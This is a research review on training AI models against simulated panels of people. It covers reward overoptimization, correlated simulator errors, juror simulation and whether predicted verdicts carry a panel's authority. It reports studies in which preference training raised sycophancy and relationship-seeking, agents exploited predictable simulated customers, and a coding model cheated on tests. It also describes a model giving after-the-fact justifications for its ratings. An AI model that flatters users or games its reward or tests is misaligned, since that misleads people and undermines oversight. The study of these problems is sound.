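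In the formula, M counts comparisons labeled by the people the policy is meant to please. A reward model fitted to 5,000 real verdicts can label ten million cases, but those labels contain no more information about the members than the original 5,000 did. A developer who sets M to ten million will therefore train the policy too far. Digital twins might justify somewhat more training, because the underlying language model already contains some information about people, which Aouad and colleagues' model doesn't account for. How much more is unknown.

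### A hundred jurors with the same blind spot

It seems natural that a policy would find it harder to fool a hundred varied panelists than one. Suppose each simulated juror's error has variance s, and the errors of any two jurors have correlation r. The variance of the error in the average of n jurors' scores is

s(r + (1 − r)/n)

With independent errors, 100 jurors cut the variance to 1% of a single juror's. With a correlation of 0.5, they leave 50.5%, and a thousand jurors would leave 50.05%. (This is the calculation behind Kohli's effective number of judges, seen from the other side.)

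*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects the formula to a policy's search for high scores. If the average error has variance v and the policy picks the highest-scoring of m candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln m) on average, provided the errors don't have unusually long tails. For 1,000 candidates and s = 1, that limit is 3.7 for one juror and 0.37 for 100 independent jurors. With a correlation of 0.5, using 100 jurors instead of one lowers the limit by less than a third, to 2.6.

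The correlation may be higher than 0.5 in a simulated panel. Kohli found 0.39 among models from seven families, whereas digital twins usually share a single language model and differ only in the record in their prompts. Low-rank reward models share their basis rewards, so an error in one basis reward affects every member who gives it weight. If members' personal weights add nothing, as Eldagla and colleagues found, the correlation is close to 1.

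Simulated panelists can hold different values and still make the same errors. Simulating both devout and secular members stops a policy from winning by pleasing only one side, but if all the simulators overrate a confident tone, a confident response still gains approval from all of them.

Afrin and Shihab's tests used ordinary reward models and language model judges, not simulated people. In one, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 math problems, and various combinations of five judges picked the best. At least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the plain average of the five judges picked a correct one for only 10%. Five judges did beat one, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and they overstated quality less. So a jury helps, but it left most of the available improvement on the table.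 (The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, which makes these percentages a poor guide to other settings.)

### PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what preference training does to a policy. Of the people who contributed to PRISM, a 2023 collection of conversations and ratings, 530 from 52 countries returned two years later to judge models trained on that collection. The policies learned from real people's recorded preferences, and simulated people judged them only after training, so the study doesn't show what happens when simulated approval is the reward.

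Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B as released
- the same model further trained on everybody's pooled preferences
- the same model trained on the same data with a personal component for each participant
- an untrained Llama model whose prompt described the participant, by demographics alone or with a summary of their earlier conversations added

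The personal component is somewhat like a low-rank reward model, describing each person by weights on a shared set of vectors. Participants talked with all four models at once in four settings: a topic of their choice, something connected with their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each setting, they picked the best opening response, continued for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the conversations.

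| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the released model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Released model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People preferred the trained models, including in the wellbeing conversations, which the training data hadn't covered. Most of the gain came from pooled preferences. The personal component added 1.5 points to the ratings, and its lead over pooled training in the final rankings was not statistically significant. This fits what Eldagla and colleagues found on the same collection.

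An automated grader then scored the models' messages on several traits from 1 to 10. Training had raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. Responses also got longer. Holding length and the other traits constant, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each point of sycophancy, and 1.1 higher for each point of relationship-seeking.

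Multiplying the changes by those associations gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity and 1.8 for sycophancy and relationship-seeking together. This estimate is crude because the associations may not be causal, but it suggests that the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking together raised approval nearly as much as the increase in specificity did.

Real approval rose along with the training objective, so this isn't overoptimization as Gao and colleagues describe it. The problem is the approval itself, which people gave after a few minutes of conversation. Kirk and colleagues cite other work that links sycophancy to less considerate behavior and relationship-seeking to emotional dependence. Even a perfect simulator of these ratings would reward sycophancy and relationship-seeking.

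### Simulated users in the same experiment

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. The simulated user ranked the real person's four conversations in one version and held its own conversations before ranking in the other.

Both versions recovered the overall order of the models well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, although the version that read real conversations swapped the top two. With only four models to put in order, those correlations are less impressive than they look. Results for individuals were much weaker:

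| Source of the ranking | Picks the person's favorite model |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated user, reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings, from the same session | 69% |

A developer might get a usable answer from such simulators about which of several policies people prefer, but training a policy on each member's simulated approval would mostly train it on noise and bias.

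Some of that bias comes from the order in which the prompt lists the models. After their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first model listed as best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time. Real people's choices stayed within four percentage points of the expected 25% in every position. Shuffling the order corrects this on average, but it can't remove biases that simulators share with people. Simulated users rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as people did.

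Simulated users were also more sycophantic toward the chatbot than real users were (3.4 against 1.2 on the same 10-point scale) and sounded less natural (2.3 against 7.3). They favored safe policy debates, such as remote work, while real users brought up abortion and recent news. In real conversations, when either side was more sycophantic, the other tended to be more sycophantic in the next turn, but in simulated ones the chatbot tended to be less sycophantic after a more sycophantic user turn. A developer who tested a policy only on simulated users could miss the escalation that happens with real ones.

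GPT-4o is an old model, and these profiles were much less detailed than the records used to build the Stanford twins, so better simulators would probably be more accurate at identifying people's favorites. That wouldn't reduce their tendency to reward flattery if the people they imitate reward it.

### Simulated users as training partners

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used simulated people in the training loop as conversation partners, not as the source of reward. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning. Some copies talked with a language model instructed to play a user, and another talked with the same model after it had been further trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two separate language models scored the conversations, so only the simulated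 user varied.

The researchers then tried the assistants on a simulator that none of them had trained with, and on 283 people who used them for writing tasks. The first two rows below are the judges' scores out of 100:

| Test | Before training | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user fitted to real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
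| Conversations with the held-out simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Real people's preference over the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the score by 20 points in conversations with that user, but real people could hardly tell the trained assistant from the untrained one. With the held-out simulator, the gain was still 12 points. Part of that gain may come from the assistant learning what the two judges score highly, since they scored all the simulated conversations. The comparison with real people is also limited because they did only writing tasks. Still, testing with a second simulator seems to reveal some, but not all, of the false progress.

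Giving the role-playing user a personality, such as impatience, and starting from real opening messages both improved the trained assistant on a benchmark of real requests, but did not close the gap. Using a larger language model to play the user brought no clear gain, while enlarging the simulator fitted to real messages did help. This is another reason to fit a panel's simulators to members' actual verdicts instead of relying on a bigger model and a better description.

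*LOGIGEN* (2026) found a related problem with predictable simulators. It trained customer-service agents to carry out requests from a simulated customer and rewarded them for making the right changes to a database. When the customer's behavior had almost no randomness, the agents earned higher rewards faster, then got worse on a separate benchmark. With more varied customers, the agents' performance held up. For a policy trained against a simulated panel, the variety has to be in the situations the policy meets. Adding randomness to the panel's verdicts wouldn't have the same effect, because an overrated response would still earn the same reward on average.

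### Safeguards during training

Most safeguards have been tried only on ordinary reward models and judges:

| Safeguard | Evidence from ordinary reward models or judges | Evidence from simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting distance from the starting model | Helps if the limit is in the right place | Apparently none |
| Penalizing uncertainty | No better than a plain average in a small test | Apparently none |
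| Fresh human verdicts between rounds | Better models in a project that retrained about weekly | Apparently none |
| More realistic or varied simulated users | Not applicable | Better results with real people (Suh and colleagues) and on a benchmark (*LOGIGEN*) |
| Reserved members, never simulated | Not applicable | Tested only with a held-out simulator |

Developers usually limit how far a policy moves from the untrained model by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Developers therefore still need another way to decide where to stop. If the penalty is too strong, the policy hardly learns. In coding tasks, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026)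 found that a strong penalty prevented cheating largely by preventing useful change, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

The same paper had more success with a narrower penalty. It trained the model with a special instruction in its prompt, but penalized only changes in the model's answers under its default prompt. Cheating fell almost to zero, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. It is unclear whether this would work when training against a simulated panel, because cheating on a coding test is a much more definite behavior than appealing to a simulator's blind spots.

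Penalizing uncertainty means lowering a response's reward when the simulators disagree about it. In Afrin and Shihab's test, this method picked a correct solution for 10.8% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for the plain average, a difference well within the noise. They also prove that it can't correct errors the simulators share. If all the simulators overrate a response by two points, their scores are the same as if the response were two points better and rated accurately, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. On a panel, the penalty would also push the policy away from responses on which real members disagree.

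The missing information has to come from outside the simulators, most obviously from fresh verdicts on the policy's latest responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that retraining reward models and policies about once a week on fresh human feedback produced better models. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln(k) to the final gold reward. With the values used above, three rounds would raise the reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to about 2.85. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction.

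A panel can also give only a fixed number of verdicts. Splitting 5,000 verdicts evenly over three rounds would leave about 1,700 for the first, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. Using perhaps 3,000 at the start and 1,000 before each later round would make more sense, although nobody seems to have worked out the best split.

Fresh verdicts improve the reward, but once the developer has trained on them, it can't also use them to measure how well training went. To measure that, the developer can keep a group of members out of the simulation and collect their verdicts on the trained policy. A policy trained on simulated versions of Ana and Ben may pick up their particular tastes, so even their real verdicts could overstate how much the wider public would like it.

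Suppose 20 reserved members each compare the policy with its starting model on 50 prompts. Their 1,000 verdicts give a margin of error of about 3 points for those 20 people, and a larger one for the public they came from. The developer repeats this comparison at several points in training, and stops when the reserved members' preference for the policy levels off while the simulated reward keeps rising. Repeated use makes this check less reliable. If ten versions of the policy are equally good, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 2.4 points too high, so the final choice needs another test on new prompts, preferably with new people.

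Reserved members would not have caught the sycophancy in PRISM-X, because its participants were real people who judged the models blind and preferred the trained ones. To catch it, a developer has to score flattery and relationship-seeking directly during training and ask members whether a chatbot should treat other people this way, which is a different question from which response they enjoyed.

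## Whether a predicted verdict carries the panel's authority

A developer whose simulated panel passed every test might want to say that the public decided how its model behaves, even though real members judged only a tiny share of the cases. The argument for saying so has three premises:

1. The panel's judgments deserve weight in deciding how the AI behaves.
2. They deserve it because of what the members would decide, whether or not the members actually do the deciding.
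3. The simulator accurately predicts what the members would decide on cases they haven't seen.

If all three premises hold, the simulator's labels deserve as much weight as the panel's own. The first is modest, since a panel has no legal power and its judgments carry weight only because its members were selected fairly and the developer promised to listen. The second is the contentious one, and a better simulator can't settle it. The third can be tested, and so far it holds only for some kinds of cases.

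### A member who wants to reconsider

Suppose a simulator that is never wrong predicts that Ruth, the devout panel member, would reject a response that helps somebody plan to leave their religion. A month later she happens to read the case, notices that the user is 19 and frightened of her parents, and asks for time to think.

Someone who accepts the second premise can reply that the developer should have asked for a prediction of what Ruth would say after reflection. But that question may have no single answer. She might accept the response after talking to a friend who left the religion and reject it after talking to her minister. A perfect simulator could forecast both results, but somebody still has to choose which one counts. Ruth chooses whom to talk to when she judges the case herself, whereas a developer who relies on a prediction makes that choice for her.

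Suppose a panelist would reject a response however long she thought about it. A predicted rejection is then right by any standard, but a developer who uses it instead of asking her still takes away one of her means of controlling the developer. People would have the same complaint about a government that canceled an election because a flawless poll had predicted the result. Few of us mind when a friend orders our usual coffee, because the stakes are lower and our coffee order was never a way to control the friend.

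So the second premise is plausible if the panel's job is to tell the developer what people want, but much less plausible if its job is to remove some decisions from the developer's control.

### Patients who can't be asked

Medical ethicists have debated a version of this question at length, about patients who can no longer make decisions. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting such a patient's choice of treatment from survey data on people with similar demographics. Critics objected that the decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations across a population, as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* puts it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalized alternative, a language model further trained on material by or about the patient.

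The original proposal for that model, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, says that one way to respect a person's autonomy is simply to get the right answer. On the opposing view, how the answer is reached also matters. One version requires a prediction to use only information that the person would accept as properly related to their preferences. By that standard, a twin that rejects a response because of Ruth's past verdicts and reasons is better than a persona that rejects it because devout people usually do, even though both give the same label.

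*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, links the doctors' disagreement to two ideas of autonomy. An accurate prediction can help if autonomy is authenticity, meaning that the decision fits your preferences, but not if it is sovereignty, meaning that you make the decision yourself. In the argument for extending a panel, the panel's authority is a matter of authenticity.

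Earp and colleagues reply to doubts about accuracy by comparing the model with the alternatives. Nobody can know for certain what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and relatives often guess wrong. Earp and colleagues cite an early prototype, built by a team that included two of their critics, that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, as good as or better than typical estimates for relatives. This is a strong defense when patients can't answer for themselves. But Ruth can answer, and a developer predicts her verdict because asking her takes time and money. That is a weaker justification, though it still matters when there are ten million verdicts to collect.

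### Taking part, and the alternative to it

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, ask what people would lose even if AI agents represented them accurately. They list six things that democratic procedures provide. Three are valuable in themselves: equal standing, control over those who act on our behalf, and participation in public life. The other three are useful results: losers have a reason to accept the outcome, people change their views by engaging with one another, and decisions draw on what many people know.

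An accurate representative can fail to provide several of these. Nobody takes part in public life by having a model predict their vote. A model fitted to an initial survey also treats the person's preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali think repeated rounds of questions could solve this, but not the loss of contact with people who disagree. People who lose also have less reason to accept the result when they can't inspect how it was reached. A developer can partly answer this objection by publishing its voting rule, but the predictions that go into the vote remain opaque.

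Lazar and Manuali also concede that these values matter much more for the coercive power of the state than for how chatbots converse, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. Their view seems right for the tone and length of a chatbot's answers, but less clearly so for cases such as Ruth's, where a trained policy will give the same kind of answer to everyone who asks.

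The best defense of simulation is that real members were never going to judge all 100,000 cases. Without simulated panelists, the developer would label the rest by its own judgment or with one reward model fitted to everybody's pooled comparisons, and no panel member authorized those labels either. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* makes a similar case about politics, where voters send representatives only coarse signals and leave them to guess the details. Some public consultation platforms already predict how participants would have voted on statements they never saw, because there are too many statements for everyone to read. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that this may make participants feel disenfranchised, and calls for a way to calculate the margin of error for totals that include predicted votes.

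Evidence from voting supports part of the reply. In the Swiss town of Aarau, only 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted on public spending. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) finds that AI representatives are more effective when they stand in for people who abstained than for voters in general, but it still concludes that participation is irreplaceable.

The reply gives a developer a good reason to use simulated labels, but it doesn't show that they carry the panel's authority. If predictions of Ruth's verdicts are better than a staff member's guesses, they are better evidence of what she wants, but the developer still decides to rely on them. The reply also becomes easier to make as simulation gets cheaper, because a developer can cut the budget for real members and then point out that nobody was going to ask them. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri,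 Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulated people because real participation is slower, costs more and meets more resistance.

### Simulated jurors

Authority is more formal in a courtroom, where the law specifies who must decide. *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) tested whether language models can stand in for jurors. About 1,200 American adults eligible for jury service each read one of four versions of a robbery case in which one defendant had confessed. They rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession increased their likelihood of finding the other defendant guilty. Three models then gave ratings in the role of each participant, based on that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

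| Source of the rating | Average error | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| The human average, given to everybody | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

All three did worse than assigning everyone the average rating would have, although nobody knows that average before asking people. These were personas run on models that are now old, so their errors are weak evidence of how accurate the best current twins are.

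The models' stated reasons are more relevant to authority. In the two versions where the confession replaced the second defendant's name with a blank or with "the other person", Claude's average ratings were about 2 at every level of education, while people's were about 6. Claude sometimes explained its low rating by saying that someone with higher education would want more evidence. Harrington and Stillwell conclude that Claude added this justification afterward and that education played no part in the rating. You can ask a juror or panel member to defend a verdict, and they may change it if they can't. But a simulator's stated reason may have had nothing to do with its verdict.

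Harrington and Stillwell also object that companies give their models hidden instructions, so lawyers can't tell whose policy shaped a simulated verdict. They quote leaked instructions but didn't test whether these caused the errors. Even so, the objection applies to simulating a panel, especially if the developer uses its own model. They are still optimistic about simulation. They trained a small open model on their participants' answers and report that it gave ratings much closer to theirs, though they hadn't yet set aside separate data to test it.

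Some objections would apply even to a perfect juror simulator. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes an October 2025 mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok unanimously acquitted a teenager. The case was based on a real one in which the judge had found guilt. In a discussion afterward, which the school also reported, the law professor Eisha Jain pointed out that real jurors can refuse to convict even when the evidence supports it, as a check on the government. Jain doubted that an AI jury would ask why the matter was a criminal case at all. A panel member can similarly say that both responses are bad, or that the developer has asked the wrong question. A simulator limited to answering "acceptable" or "not acceptable" can't do this, so the developer should at least give real members a way to reject the question and record how often they use it.

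Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases* adds that jurors who give a verdict show they are willing to be held accountable for punishing someone. This objection to predicted verdicts is weaker for panels, because a member who clicks "reject" at home, under a code number, bears little of that accountability. So if anybody answers for the model's behavior, it has to be the developer.

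Courts already predict jurors' reactions for some purposes. A judge deciding whether to let a jury hear a confession may ask how a "reasonable juror" would understand it, usually relying on intuition. A good simulator could improve on that intuition, but the judge would still make the ruling, and real jurors would still return the verdict. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar division of labor, in which language models help write judicial opinions while a human judge keeps final control and responsibility. Used this way, a simulated panel would advise a person who remains responsible for the decision.

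### Habermolt

A simulated verdict might gain some authority if the person it represents can see and change it. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried this on a public website in *HABERMOLT*. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. On a schedule the user sets, the agent joins discussions without consulting them, writes an opinion on their behalf and ranks proposed consensus statements. The site combines the rankings to pick a winning statement. Users can later edit anything their agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result. By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

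The team measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means nearly the same meaning. The average was 0.745 for 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own, and 0.649 for 33 opinions that agents wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).

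The similar opinions resemble the under-dispersion in other simulations, and they suggest that an agent without a recent answer on the topic tends to give the model's default answer. They aren't necessarily wrong, since users may really agree. Thirty-three is also a small number, and people who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views.

In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one, even though a weekly email showed each user the action most likely to misrepresent them. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing, and say that getting users to come back was at least as hard as representing them faithfully.

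The site also had no way to distinguish users who edited an opinion to fix the agent's mistake from users who had changed their minds. If a panel's simulator misread Ruth, the labels it gave in her name never represented her, and the developer should correct them and look for similar errors. If she changed her mind, the old labels did represent her at the time, and the change should apply from the next round of training. On Habermolt, a correction to an agent's notes affected only future opinions, so earlier opinions kept the same mistake unless the user found and edited each one.

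A panel has an advantage over a website because its members are paid, so the developer can make checking predictions part of their job. Members should judge each case before they see the prediction, so it doesn't sway them. But if each of 100 members checks 50 predictions, they cover 5,000 out of ten million, or one in 2,000. Checking can show how often the simulator misrepresents people, but members still won't have approved the predictions they didn't check.

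### Consent and withdrawal

Members agree to let the developer record their verdicts, but Bonagiri and colleagues argue that consent to the use of your data does not cover being modeled. They propose separate permissions for collecting data, modeling the person, running simulations, acting on the person's behalf, sharing with others and any later use. Ruth might allow a simulator to label training cases but not let the marketing department use it to find out which arguments would win her over. The marketing department would need no new data or technology to do this, so a promise in a consent form is weak protection unless the developer also restricts access and logs every use.

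They also want people to be able to say "this does not represent me" without proving a technical fault. European data protection law already gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, but these rights are hard to exercise when the "data" is a simulated response or a set of numbers inside a model.

How far a member can withdraw depends on the simulator. A digital twin is easy to delete if the member's record is only in a prompt. With a low-rank reward model, the developer can delete the member's own weights at once, but her verdicts also influenced the basis rewards that all members share, and removing that influence requires a refit. A policy already trained on her simulated labels would need retraining, which few developers would do for one person. An honest developer would explain in the consent form that a member can stop new predictions at any time, that the next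 refit will leave out her verdicts, and that models already released will not change.

Consent also has to be fair between members. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that the data needed to build accurate twins is unevenly spread across the population. If Ana has left a long record and Dev a short one, their simulated votes count equally, but Ana's is more likely to match what she thinks.

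### How long a verdict lasts

Even a person's real verdict is an imperfect predictor of what they would say next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons among dozens of others. In the larger of two studies, which recruited 82 people and showed each of the six twice per session, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on uncontroversial comparisons, but 86% to 88% on controversial ones. They were also less consistent on comparisons they found difficult.

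A typical person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, so two of their answers match with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%. Allowing for differences in consistency between people raises the average to about 80%, close to the rate at which the Stanford participants repeated their survey answers. On contested cases, then, about one verdict in seven isn't the member's usual answer for that fortnight.

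Some of the inconsistency may be more than random error. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each session separately, the models for the same person often made different predictions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that people's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect their eventual preferences. A panel could treat each member's first few cases as practice.

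Two weeks is too short to measure how fast views change, so these studies can't establish how long a verdict stays valid. A developer could estimate this by asking members some of their old contested cases again every few months. If 80% of answers match after two weeks and 65% after a year, the 15-point difference suggests that views have changed, or that members have learned from being on the panel. Refitting a jury on new members keeps it close to the population, but doesn't show whether Ruth's verdict from three years ago still represents her views.

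### Terms both sides could accept

People who think authority depends on taking part don't usually object to all delegation. They elect representatives and appoint lawyers, and what they insist on is choosing the delegate, setting limits and being able to dismiss it. The panel could do the same with its simulator by voting on a limited mandate. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, ask for similar protections in government. They want the people whom a simulation represents to help design it, instead of only commenting on the results, and they want independent validation, a traceable record of who made each decision and a formal way to contest the outcome. For a panel, the mandate might say:

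- which kinds of case the simulator may label, and which always go to real members
- the highest error rate the panel will tolerate, with somebody outside the developer doing the measuring
- that a member's own verdict always replaces the prediction, and that a member can reopen a case without giving a reason
- when the mandate ends, unless the panel renews it
- who at the developer answers for the labels

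People who care only about what members would decide lose little under these terms. They would want the error limit and the fresh verdicts anyway, since both make the labels more accurate, though they might lose some good predictions when a mandate lapses. People who care about taking part would have to accept that no member looked at most of the labels. In return, the developer could claim only that it trained the model on predictions of the panel's judgments, under rules the panel approved. It could not claim that the public decided each case.

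Members can also be outvoted on the mandate itself. If 90 members approve it and Ruth is among the ten who don't, a majority has authorized a model of her against her will. Letting each member decide about their own simulation would avoid this, but if Ruth refused, she would have no vote on any case she didn't judge herself. If most of those who refuse are devout, the simulated panel would lose the members whose verdicts are hardest to predict. The developer would then have to send more of the cases about religion to real members and pay for their judgments.
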